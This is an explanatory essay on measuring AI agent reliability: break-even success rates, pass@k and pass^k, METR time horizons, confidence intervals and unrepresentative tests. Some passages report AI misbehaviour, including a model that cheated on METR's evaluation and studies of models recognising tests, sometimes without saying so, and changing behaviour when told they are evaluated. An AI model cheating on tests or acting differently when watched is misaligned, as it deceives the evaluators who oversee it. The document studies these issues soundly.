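If the required success rate can be set anywhere, the claim that an agent can enter invoice totals could be true whether the agent succeeds 99% of the time or 5%. A buyer seems to learn nothing from the claim, and a seller whose agent does badly can defend it by lowering the required rate.

Jaster's comparison with "tall" gives a partial answer. One person may be right to call a boy tall while another is right to say he isn't, because they apply different standards to the same height. Likewise, a manager whose clerk checks every entry may be right to say that the agent can enter totals, while a manager who pays suppliers overnight without anyone checking the entries may be right to say that it can't.

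A claim that an AI system is reliable has a definite meaning once a standard is set, and the system's success rate is the same whichever standard the speaker picks. People who hear a boy called tall usually know whom the speaker is comparing him with, but a product announcement reaches thousands of buyers who don't know what standard the seller had in mind. Readers of the *International AI Safety Report* had a similar problem when it used "reliably" for a success rate of 80%. The person making the claim therefore has to state the standard.

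A success rate that suits researchers tracking progress may be far too low for a bookkeeper, so a single number for the whole field may not suit everybody. The law doesn't set a required success rate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) found that regulators in Europe and the United States treat evaluation as indispensable but leave its technical details mostly to industry. The EU's AI Act requires providers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The US standards body NIST asks for documented tests and metrics but does not prescribe what would be sufficient.

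An evaluator could also publish the rate without setting a threshold. This is usually her best policy, because a reader can compare 89.1% with any threshold, whereas an agent reported only as having passed an 80% threshold could have a rate of 81% or 99%. The company still has to decide whether to use the agent, and it can work out a threshold from what it stands to gain and lose.

### A threshold from gains and losses

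Let r be the agent's success rate, b the benefit of a success and c the cost of a failure, both compared with not using the agent. On average, each attempt brings in r × b and loses (1 − r) × c. Using the agent pays if the first amount is larger:

r × b > (1 − r) × c

r × (b + c) > c

r > c/(b + c)

If a failure costs nine times what a success gains, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 90%.

| Cost of a failure, as a multiple of the gain from a success | Success rate needed |
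|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

Suppose each entry the agent makes saves £2 of a clerk's time, but a wrong one costs £20 to correct. The company then gains £2 from each success and loses £18 from each failure, so it needs a success rate of at least 90% to break even.

| Kind of invoice | Success rate | Gain from right entries | Loss from wrong entries | Net |
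|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Printed | 95% | £1,330 | £630 | +£700 |
| Scanned | 80% | £320 | £720 | −£400 |
| Handwritten | 50% | £60 | £540 | −£480 |
| All | 89.1% | £1,710 | £1,890 | −£180 |

The company loses money if the agent handles every kind of invoice, but makes £700 if the agent handles only printed ones. A manager who compared the overall success rate with the threshold would have rejected the agent and missed this profitable use.

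The calculation assumes that the clerk never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that 2% of her entries are wrong and that each error also costs £20 to correct. Her average cost per invoice is then £2.40, and the agent is cheaper if 20 × (1 − r) is less than 2.40, so r must be above 88%. The agent's success rate on the whole batch is now high enough. Anyone who requires a 99% success rate from a machine should check whether the person it would replace achieves that rate.

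Averages suit a company with many small invoices, whose gains and losses will roughly even out over a year. They suit a company less well if one wrong payment could bankrupt it, because it may not survive to collect the later gains. El Filali and Bedar similarly warn that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score looks strong. In such cases, the company should limit what one failure can cost, for example by having a person approve large payments, before it debates what success rate to require.

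### Cheap checks and second attempts

A check lowers the threshold because it makes failures cheaper. Suppose the clerk can compare an entry with its invoice for 50p and always notices a mistake. When the agent is right, the company saves £2 and spends 50p. When the agent is wrong, the clerk enters the total herself, as she would have done anyway, so the company loses only the 50p spent on checking. The agent is worth using if it is right more than 25% of the time, so even its 50% success rate on handwriting is good enough.

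The threshold depends on how many mistakes the check catches and how much it costs. If the clerk misses one mistake in ten, and each missed mistake costs £20, the threshold rises from 25% to about 61%. If having her read a difficult handwritten page costs as much as having her enter the total, checking saves nothing.

The agent could also check its own work, but then it has to act on what it finds. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models on industrial data analysis in which the agent should stop or change course after a failed check. In matched situations, the agents decided correctly 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. Even when they correctly reported that a check had failed, they made the wrong decision in 201 of 272 cases. Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them, but 12 of the 13 still decided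 correctly less than half the time after a failed check.

When a check does catch a failure, the agent can often try again. Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

Peng and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and others and pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and others. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the rest, the formulas are:

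pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k

pass^k = r^k

If an agent succeeds 70% of the time, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The same agent can therefore sound nearly perfect when its developer reports only pass@3, or hopeless when a rival reports only pass^3.

Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer with good tests, because she can keep a version that passes and discard the rest. The same is true for a mathematician whose software can check a proof. Pass^k is the right measure for a help desk, because customers keep asking the same question and each of them needs the right answer. For an invoice that the agent enters once, with no check, the right measure is the plain success rate.

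The formulas can give very inaccurate results when the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the agent is always right on seven invoices out of ten and always wrong on the other three. Its success rate is still 70%, but pass@3 and pass^3 are also 70%, because repeating an invoice never changes the result.

Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied METR's data on AI agents that attempted the same tasks several times. They found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, while independence would predict about 60% (reported in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Retrying therefore helps less than the formula implies, and a company should measure the benefit on its own invoices.

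### Long chains of steps

When every step of a job must succeed, the success rate at each step must be higher than the rate required for the whole job. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability r, a job of n steps succeeds with probability r^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will complete 100 steps without a mistake 36.6% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs a rate of about 99.9% per step. If a company's month-end report needs 20 correct entries, an agent that gets each entry right 89.1% of the time will produce a correct report about one month in ten.

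*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, gives a similar example, in which a job of 20 steps, each with a 95% success rate, succeeds about 36% of the time. It adds that errors are often correlated and can cascade. But correlation can also raise the chance that a whole job succeeds, so the paper isn't quite right to conclude from this that the formula gives an upper bound in practice. Suppose all 100 of an agent's steps succeed on good days and all of them fail on bad days. If 99% of days are good, the agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and also completes the whole job 99% of the time.

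An agent that can recover from mistakes will also succeed more often than the formula predicts. If the agent in the earlier example notices and repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.5% and it completes all 100 steps 61% of the time. But small, unnoticed inaccuracies can make later steps harder, so the rate per step may fall as the job goes on. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors compound over long runs as an open question. A company should treat the formula's result as a first estimate and replace it with a success rate measured by running the whole job repeatedly.

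### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, not by the number of steps. An evaluator can calculate a horizon for any success rate, not only 50%. Nguyen and Fithian describe the method for METR's current set of 228 tasks, which mostly involve software.

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks without enough valid times.
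2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

4. METR reads off the time at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80%.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The formula implies that the odds fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length.

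On METR's original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is about 3.4 doublings of the shorter one, so the odds of success fell by about a third with each doubling of task length. Somebody who needs the agent to succeed four times in five would need to keep its tasks to about half an hour, even though its better-known 50% horizon is nearly five hours.

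According to Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR mainly reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate robustly. A 99% horizon would depend on a handful of failures on short tasks, and a few badly worded instructions could account for most of those. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), says that the data were too limited to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. It also reports that the trend was similar at 50% and 80%. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, but they had doubled about every 204 days, compared with about every 207 days for the 50% horizons.

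A 50% success rate is a sensible convention for tracking progress, but it would suit a user only if a failure harmed her no more than a success helped her.

The latest horizons are too long for the test to measure well. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR's chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, whose 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's June result for GPT-5.6 Sol also wasn't robust, because the model cheated.

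A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR tested. A METR (2026) note on the method's limits reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within METR's tasks, length is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with the time a task takes a human, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are also hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in length. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is near the top of that range.

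### Whether agents have a half-life

A buyer could work out the 99% horizon from the 50% one if success rates fell with task length in some simple way. Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

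Engineers use the same formula for parts that fail at a constant rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) applies it to AI agents, with task length in place of hours in service. Ord thought a constant failure rate would make sense if a long task were a series of subtasks that all had to succeed, and if agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system when Ord wrote, had a measured 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, about 0.25, close enough given the noise in the data. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes.

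The gap widens at higher success rates. The figures for 90% and 99% in this table are extrapolated from the two curves for Opus 4.5, and nobody has measured them.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, explaining in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he had changed his mind because of a more flexible model, the Weibull curve. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If people and AI agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks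 and worse on very short ones.

Opus 4.5 still puzzled him because he had expected the wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons to come with a low, human-like k, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. He suspects that there is too little data on any single model. He also notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and neither curve clearly fits the data better. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", though much useful work needs that level of reliability.

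Zhao raises a more basic problem, which Ord had noticed in a footnote to his first paper. Even a perfectly measured curve can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. For example, half the tasks at every length might be easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The failure rate would be constant within each task, but across all tasks the 50% horizon would be about 97 minutes and the 80% horizon about 20 minutes. A single constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would predict an 80% horizon of about 31 minutes. The overall failure rate seems to fall because the long tasks that the agent completes are nearly all easy ones.

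Repeated attempts at the same task can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task will both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If both attempts succeed more often than that, the failure rate is probably rising within tasks.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling rates. In the older data, all five leading models showed signs of rising rates, at least on average over part of the task. In the newer data, these signs depended on which tasks Zhao included, and they disappeared for every leading model when Zhao used only tasks with human times measured by METR. The test also assumes that attempts are independent once we account for the task's difficulty, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, but the data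 can't confirm either assumption.

None of this gives a company the 99% horizon it might want. A company with a job that takes a clerk two minutes and needs a 99% success rate should test the agent on many two-minute jobs and ignore the agent's 50% horizon.

### When one success is enough to do harm

The formula for the threshold also applies to an attacker, whose gains and losses are very different from the company's. If a hacker loses a hundredth as much from a failed attempt as they gain from a success, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 1/101, or about 1%. A criminal may therefore find a model useful even if it fails too often for bookkeeping.

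In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, credited Claude Mythos Preview with completing a simulated 32-step network attack, which it had done in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who required a 50% or 80% success rate would have had to report that the model couldn't carry out the attack. But if the true rate was 30% and attempts are independent, an attacker with five attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A 30% rate is also high for a task this long, since completing 32 independent steps 30% of the time requires a success rate of about 96% on each step.

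The 83% figure applies only if the attacker can keep trying. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. This is less of a problem for attackers who can try a different company each time.

An attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked, so pass@k is the right measure. A novice with 100 sets of instructions for a biological weapon, only one of them correct, may have no way to tell which, and testing each set might take months and expensive materials. For the novice, the success rate of a single answer matters much more.

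A single success under any conditions is still not enough to call a capability dangerous, since even UNIFORM, with its random tokens, could produce working malware by chance. It is better to multiply the success rate by the number of attempts people are likely to make. If attackers make 10,000 independent attempts a year, and a developer wants the chance of any success to stay below 1%, the success rate has to be below about one in a million. A developer that can detect and ban attackers after a few attempts can tolerate a higher rate.

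AI developers don't set thresholds this way in their safety frameworks, which define when a model needs stronger safeguards. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability was meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Anthropic's was significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining such weapons and using them. Google DeepMind's referred to extra expected harm on a severe scale, which comes closest to a rate because expected harm depends on a harm's probability as well as its size. None of these thresholds included a success rate, so an evaluator had to judge whether help that worked three times in ten was "meaningful" or "significant".

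There are good reasons for the vague wording. A fixed rate could be wrong for most of the attacks a framework covers, and a developer might be tempted to stop testing once a model scored just below it. But a framework could at least require evaluators to state the success rate per attempt, how many attempts they expect an attacker to get, and whether the attacker could recognise a success. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts unnoticed will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

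## Estimating the success rate from a limited test

A threshold is useful only to someone who knows roughly how often a system succeeds. An evaluator can't observe a modal success rate directly, so she has to estimate it from a track record. Suppose she tests the invoice agent on ten invoices from last month's post, and it enters eight totals correctly.

She has to make two inferences to say anything about next year's work. The first is from the ten runs to all of last month's invoices, and the second is from last month's invoices to the ones the company cares about. Testing more of last month's invoices makes the first inference safer but doesn't improve the second.

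### What eight successes in ten can show

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, the natural estimate of its success rate is 80%, but a much better or much worse agent could also have succeeded eight times. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If many evaluators ran such tests and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

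For eight successes in ten independent trials, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small tests, runs from about 49% to 94%. It contains every rate r that satisfies this condition:

|0.8 − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/10)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the true rate and the rate measured in a test of this size. If the true rate were 49%, the standard error would be about 16 points, and a result of 80% would be about 1.96 standard errors above the true rate.

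A simpler formula, the normal interval, uses the observed 0.8 in place of r inside the square root. It gives 55% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. Normal intervals can also be too narrow. In one set of comparisons in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, partly because small samples gave unstable standard errors. With a fixed reference value for the variance, they contained it 87% to 95% of the time.

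An evaluator needs about four times as many trials to halve the width of an interval. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. The ledger example had 855 successes in 960 attempts, which gives an interval of 87% to 91%. That range includes both of the break-even rates calculated earlier, 88% and 90%, so even 960 attempts aren't enough to tell whether the agent would save the company money. For handwritten invoices, with 30 successes in 60 attempts, the interval is 38% to 62%.

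### The cost of showing 99.9%

If an agent gets everything right, its failure rate may still be well above zero. Let f be the failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n, and the highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a perfect result satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

After n correct entries in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The failure rate could still be about 1% after 300 correct entries, and as high as 26% after ten, using the exact calculation.

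To show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, the evaluator needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure. The agent has to be much better than 99.9% to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would pass only 5% of the time, one with 99.95% would pass 22% of the time, and one with 99.99% would pass 74% of the time. If the evaluator allows one failure, she needs about 4,700 trials.

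Checking 3,000 invoice entries at 50p each costs £1,500, which is affordable. But if each task takes a skilled person eight hours, having someone do 3,000 of them to establish the right answers would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 working years. This is one reason to be sceptical of claims that an agent is 99.9% reliable on long jobs.

The rule also applies to dangerous capabilities, with successes and failures swapped. If a model fails at ten simulated attacks, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. The developer in the earlier example who needed a rate below one in a million would have to run about three million attacks and see every one fail. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, not to find the best an agent can do. That is right when the agent succeeds, since one genuine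 success shows that the attack is possible, but an agent that fails every time in a small sample could still have a substantial success rate.

### Ten runs on each of a hundred tasks

These calculations assume independent trials, but evaluators often run each task several times. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each and succeeds in 700 of the 1,000 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error is 1.4 points and the interval is about 67% to 73%. But an agent that can't read one supplier's layout will probably fail on that supplier's invoice all ten times. The last nine failures confirm that this invoice is hard for the agent, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would do on other invoices.

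Tasks can differ widely in difficulty. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) gave 750 tasks to 24 models and counted a task as solved only if a model succeeded in all three runs. Of these tasks, 31% were solved by none of the models and 2% were solved by all of them.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out a model that separates the two kinds of variation. It works like this:

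1. Chance determines which tasks enter the test. Each task has its own success probability, ρ, for the agent in question.
2. The evaluator runs each task several times. Each run succeeds with probability ρ, independently of the other runs.

With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate (the square of its standard error) is

τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(M × N)

Here τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

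Suppose the agent has a 95% chance of success on half of all tasks and a 45% chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 70%, τ² is 0.0625 and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is 0.1475.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 100 runs each | 10,000 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

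Ten runs on each of 100 tasks give about as much information as 272 independent trials, so the interval should be about 65% to 75%. Another 9,000 runs on the same tasks would barely narrow it. One run on each of 1,000 different tasks would be far more informative than ten runs on each of 100, though writing the extra tasks would usually take more work than repeating the existing ones.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test of 20 tasks, run 20 times each, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48.25% however they analysed it. The standard error was 7.3 points when they accounted for which runs came from the same task, and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 runs as independent. The second figure kept shrinking as they added runs, even though the evidence still came from only 20 tasks.

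According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task. With the original 170 tasks, that makes about 1,360 runs per model, but far fewer independent trials, because an agent's attempts at the same task often have the same result.

Repeated runs are enough if the tasks in the test are the only ones that matter. The landlord from the earlier example receives the same 40 bills every month, so he can estimate the agent's success rate as precisely as he likes by running it on those 40 more times. The company in the ledger example will receive new invoices, so it has to allow for variation between them.

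Its 960 attempts may also not be fully independent. Suppose they came from 80 suppliers with 12 invoices each. In the extreme case, where the agent gets either all or none of each supplier's invoices right, the test gives only 80 independent results, and the interval widens from 87–91% to about 80–94%.

### What the hierarchical model found

Milletarì and Kundu applied their model to Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks in booking, car insurance, consulting, retail and banking support. They compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

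On the banking tasks, the success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The standard error of the 14.5-point gain was only 1.2 points, because both versions attempted the same tasks and most of the variation in difficulty cancelled out. It would have been about 4.5 points if they had attempted different tasks. Anyone comparing two agents should therefore give them the same tasks if possible.

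Although the average rose, the model did worse on 28 of the 104 banking tasks and better on 69. Many of these changes were small enough to be chance. In retail the gain was only 3.9 points.

Across all five businesses, the trained model was clearly better on a single attempt. With five attempts, the difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 the two versions scored almost the same. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, and enabled it to solve few new ones.

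This result covers one model on one benchmark. Extending it to business work in general would also require treating the five businesses as a sample and applying the same formula to them. Five is a very small sample, no matter how many tasks each business contains.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An evaluator who has run a task N times and seen c successes can estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The usual estimates are

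pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the N recorded runs, that have at least one success. The second gives the share that have no failures. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the test.

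Suppose the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and we want pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures. The estimate is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives a much higher figure, 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The two numbers differ because the shortcut is equivalent to drawing eight runs with replacement, so the same successful run can count several times. This makes the shortcut's estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, but the shortcut would average 28.7% over many tests of ten runs. Tests with nine or ten successes raise the average more than tests with six or seven lower it.

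Being right on average doesn't make the unbiased estimate reliable in a single test of ten runs.

| Successes in ten runs | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% |

One more success would have multiplied the unbiased estimate by nine. Neither estimate from eight successes is precise, because the true success rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%, which puts pass^8 between 0.3% and 63%. Even with 80 successes in 100 runs, when the two estimates would be close together at 15.6% and 16.8%, pass^8 could still be anywhere from 7% to 32%.

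For pass@2, the same ten runs give 97.8% with the unbiased estimate and 96% with the shortcut, so the choice between them matters less. Evaluators should be most careful when k is nearly as large as the number of runs.

With several tasks, she should estimate pass^k for each one and then average the results. In the example where half the tasks have a 95% success rate and half have 45%, the average pass^8 is 33%. Raising the overall 70% to the eighth power would give only 6%.

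### Tests that don't resemble the job

The second inference requires the invoices in the test to resemble those in the relevant class. Suppose the seller supplies 1,000 printed invoices and the agent gets 950 right. The interval is 93.5% to 96.2%, which is narrow but excludes the agent's 89.1% success rate on the company's own mix. As Milletarì and Kundu put it, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix," so testing more printed invoices would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

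The makers of a benchmark may deliberately pick hard cases, unlike a seller, who picks easy ones. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, advises making a new benchmark hard enough that leading models score between 0.1% and 10%, to leave room for improvement. A score on such a test is a poor guide to success in everyday work and may be far too low. Press also complains that many benchmarks set tasks that people never do, such as sorting sentences into 19 categories of sentiment.

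*OWE-Bench* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Agents develop solutions to engineering tasks on practice cases, and the benchmark then scores the solutions on hidden ones. On five of the nine tasks whose practice cases were drawn in the same way as the hidden ones, practice scores exceeded hidden scores by at most 3.1 points. The agents also predicted their own scores, and they did so much better for practice cases than for hidden ones. On 14 tasks where they had predicted their practice scores closely, they expected to do 7 points worse on the hidden cases but did 20 points worse. Their 80% intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs, and in 44% the score fell below the interval.

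Tests and jobs also often differ in how requests are worded. When *RealSWE* (2026) restated benchmark problems as realistic requests from users, coding agents solved fewer of them. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. The person making the request may matter too. In *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a customer-support agent dealt with simulated customers of different personalities. Its pass rate on one task was 50% with some and 100% with others, but the experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks, so the difference may well be chance.

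### Too few hard cases

A test may include too few hard cases to estimate the success rate on them reliably. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, which helps explain why METR doesn't trust horizons above that length. If an agent succeeded on all five, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 45%. Running each task eight times would produce 40 results, but still from only five tasks. An estimate for longer tasks therefore depends mostly on extending the curve from shorter ones, and on the assumption that the five are typical of long work.

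An evaluator can deliberately include more hard cases as long as she corrects for it afterwards. In a random sample of 96 of the invoices the agent attempts, only about six would be handwritten. She could instead test 100 of each kind. If the agent gets 95 printed, 80 scanned and 50 handwritten totals right, its raw score is 225/300, or 75%. That isn't a forecast for the company, but she can weight each rate by that kind's share of the agent's attempts:

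0.729 × 95% + 0.208 × 80% + 0.063 × 50% = 89.1%

She then has both a reasonable estimate for handwriting and the right overall rate. Pan and colleagues recommend testing representative conditions first and then looking for the boundaries where failures become more likely or more severe. Results from the second stage shouldn't go into the average without weights, because the evaluator chose those cases for their difficulty.

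### Passing the tests and being accepted

Some tests use realistic tasks but an unrealistic success condition. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined five AI models' fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

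The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection partly reflects taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would be adjusted to 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still an average of 24.2 points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7 points). Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the original problem.

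METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the automated tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one exception. OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests among the problems that its model often failed, so the assumption may hold less often elsewhere in the benchmark. The gap is still large enough that a benchmark score of 60% doesn't guarantee that a project could merge 60% of a model's repairs.

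### Models that recognise a test

The second inference also fails if a system behaves differently because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell a test from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

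Li and colleagues then calculated how often a model would give a higher score to a randomly chosen evaluation than to a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The models ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, which may be more than it notices unprompted. Some of the apparent skill may also come from the choice of transcripts, since models judged ordinary conversations differently depending on which model had written the replies.

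Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention that it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share in which the model mentioned the evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

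Recognising a test affects a model's success rate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values slant their answers, added a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the slant, and almost every model changed in the same direction. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test.

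None of this shows how much recognising a test would change a success rate on ordinary work. An invoice agent may have no reason to behave differently when tested, but a longer test of the same kind couldn't rule out a difference. If the agent read each invoice twice in tests but only once in ordinary use, it might score 97% in every test and 89% in the office.

The company can largely avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the agent's live entries. The agent then has no test to recognise, and the sample contains real wording and hard cases in roughly their true proportions. Checking 300 entries a month at 50p each would cost £150 a month. The company still has to assume that next month's invoices will resemble this month's. An evaluator testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack can't wait for live results, so she must use a test that the model may recognise.

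## What a single success rate leaves out

The company can learn its agent's success rate fairly precisely by checking live entries. But another agent with the same rate might suit the company much better or much worse, so reliability may involve more than a high enough success rate in the right situations.

### Two systems that score 50%

System A has a 50% chance of success on every task, and its attempts are independent. System B always succeeds on half the tasks and never succeeds on the rest. Both have a success rate of 50%.

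| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One attempt at a random task succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Three attempts at the same random task all succeed | 12.5% | 50% |
| At least one of three attempts at the same task succeeds | 87.5% | 50% |
| One attempt at each of three random tasks, all succeed | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The programmer described earlier, who has good tests, should prefer A. The help desk should prefer B if it can find out which questions B answers correctly. A and B are equally useful to a company that enters each new invoice once and never checks it.

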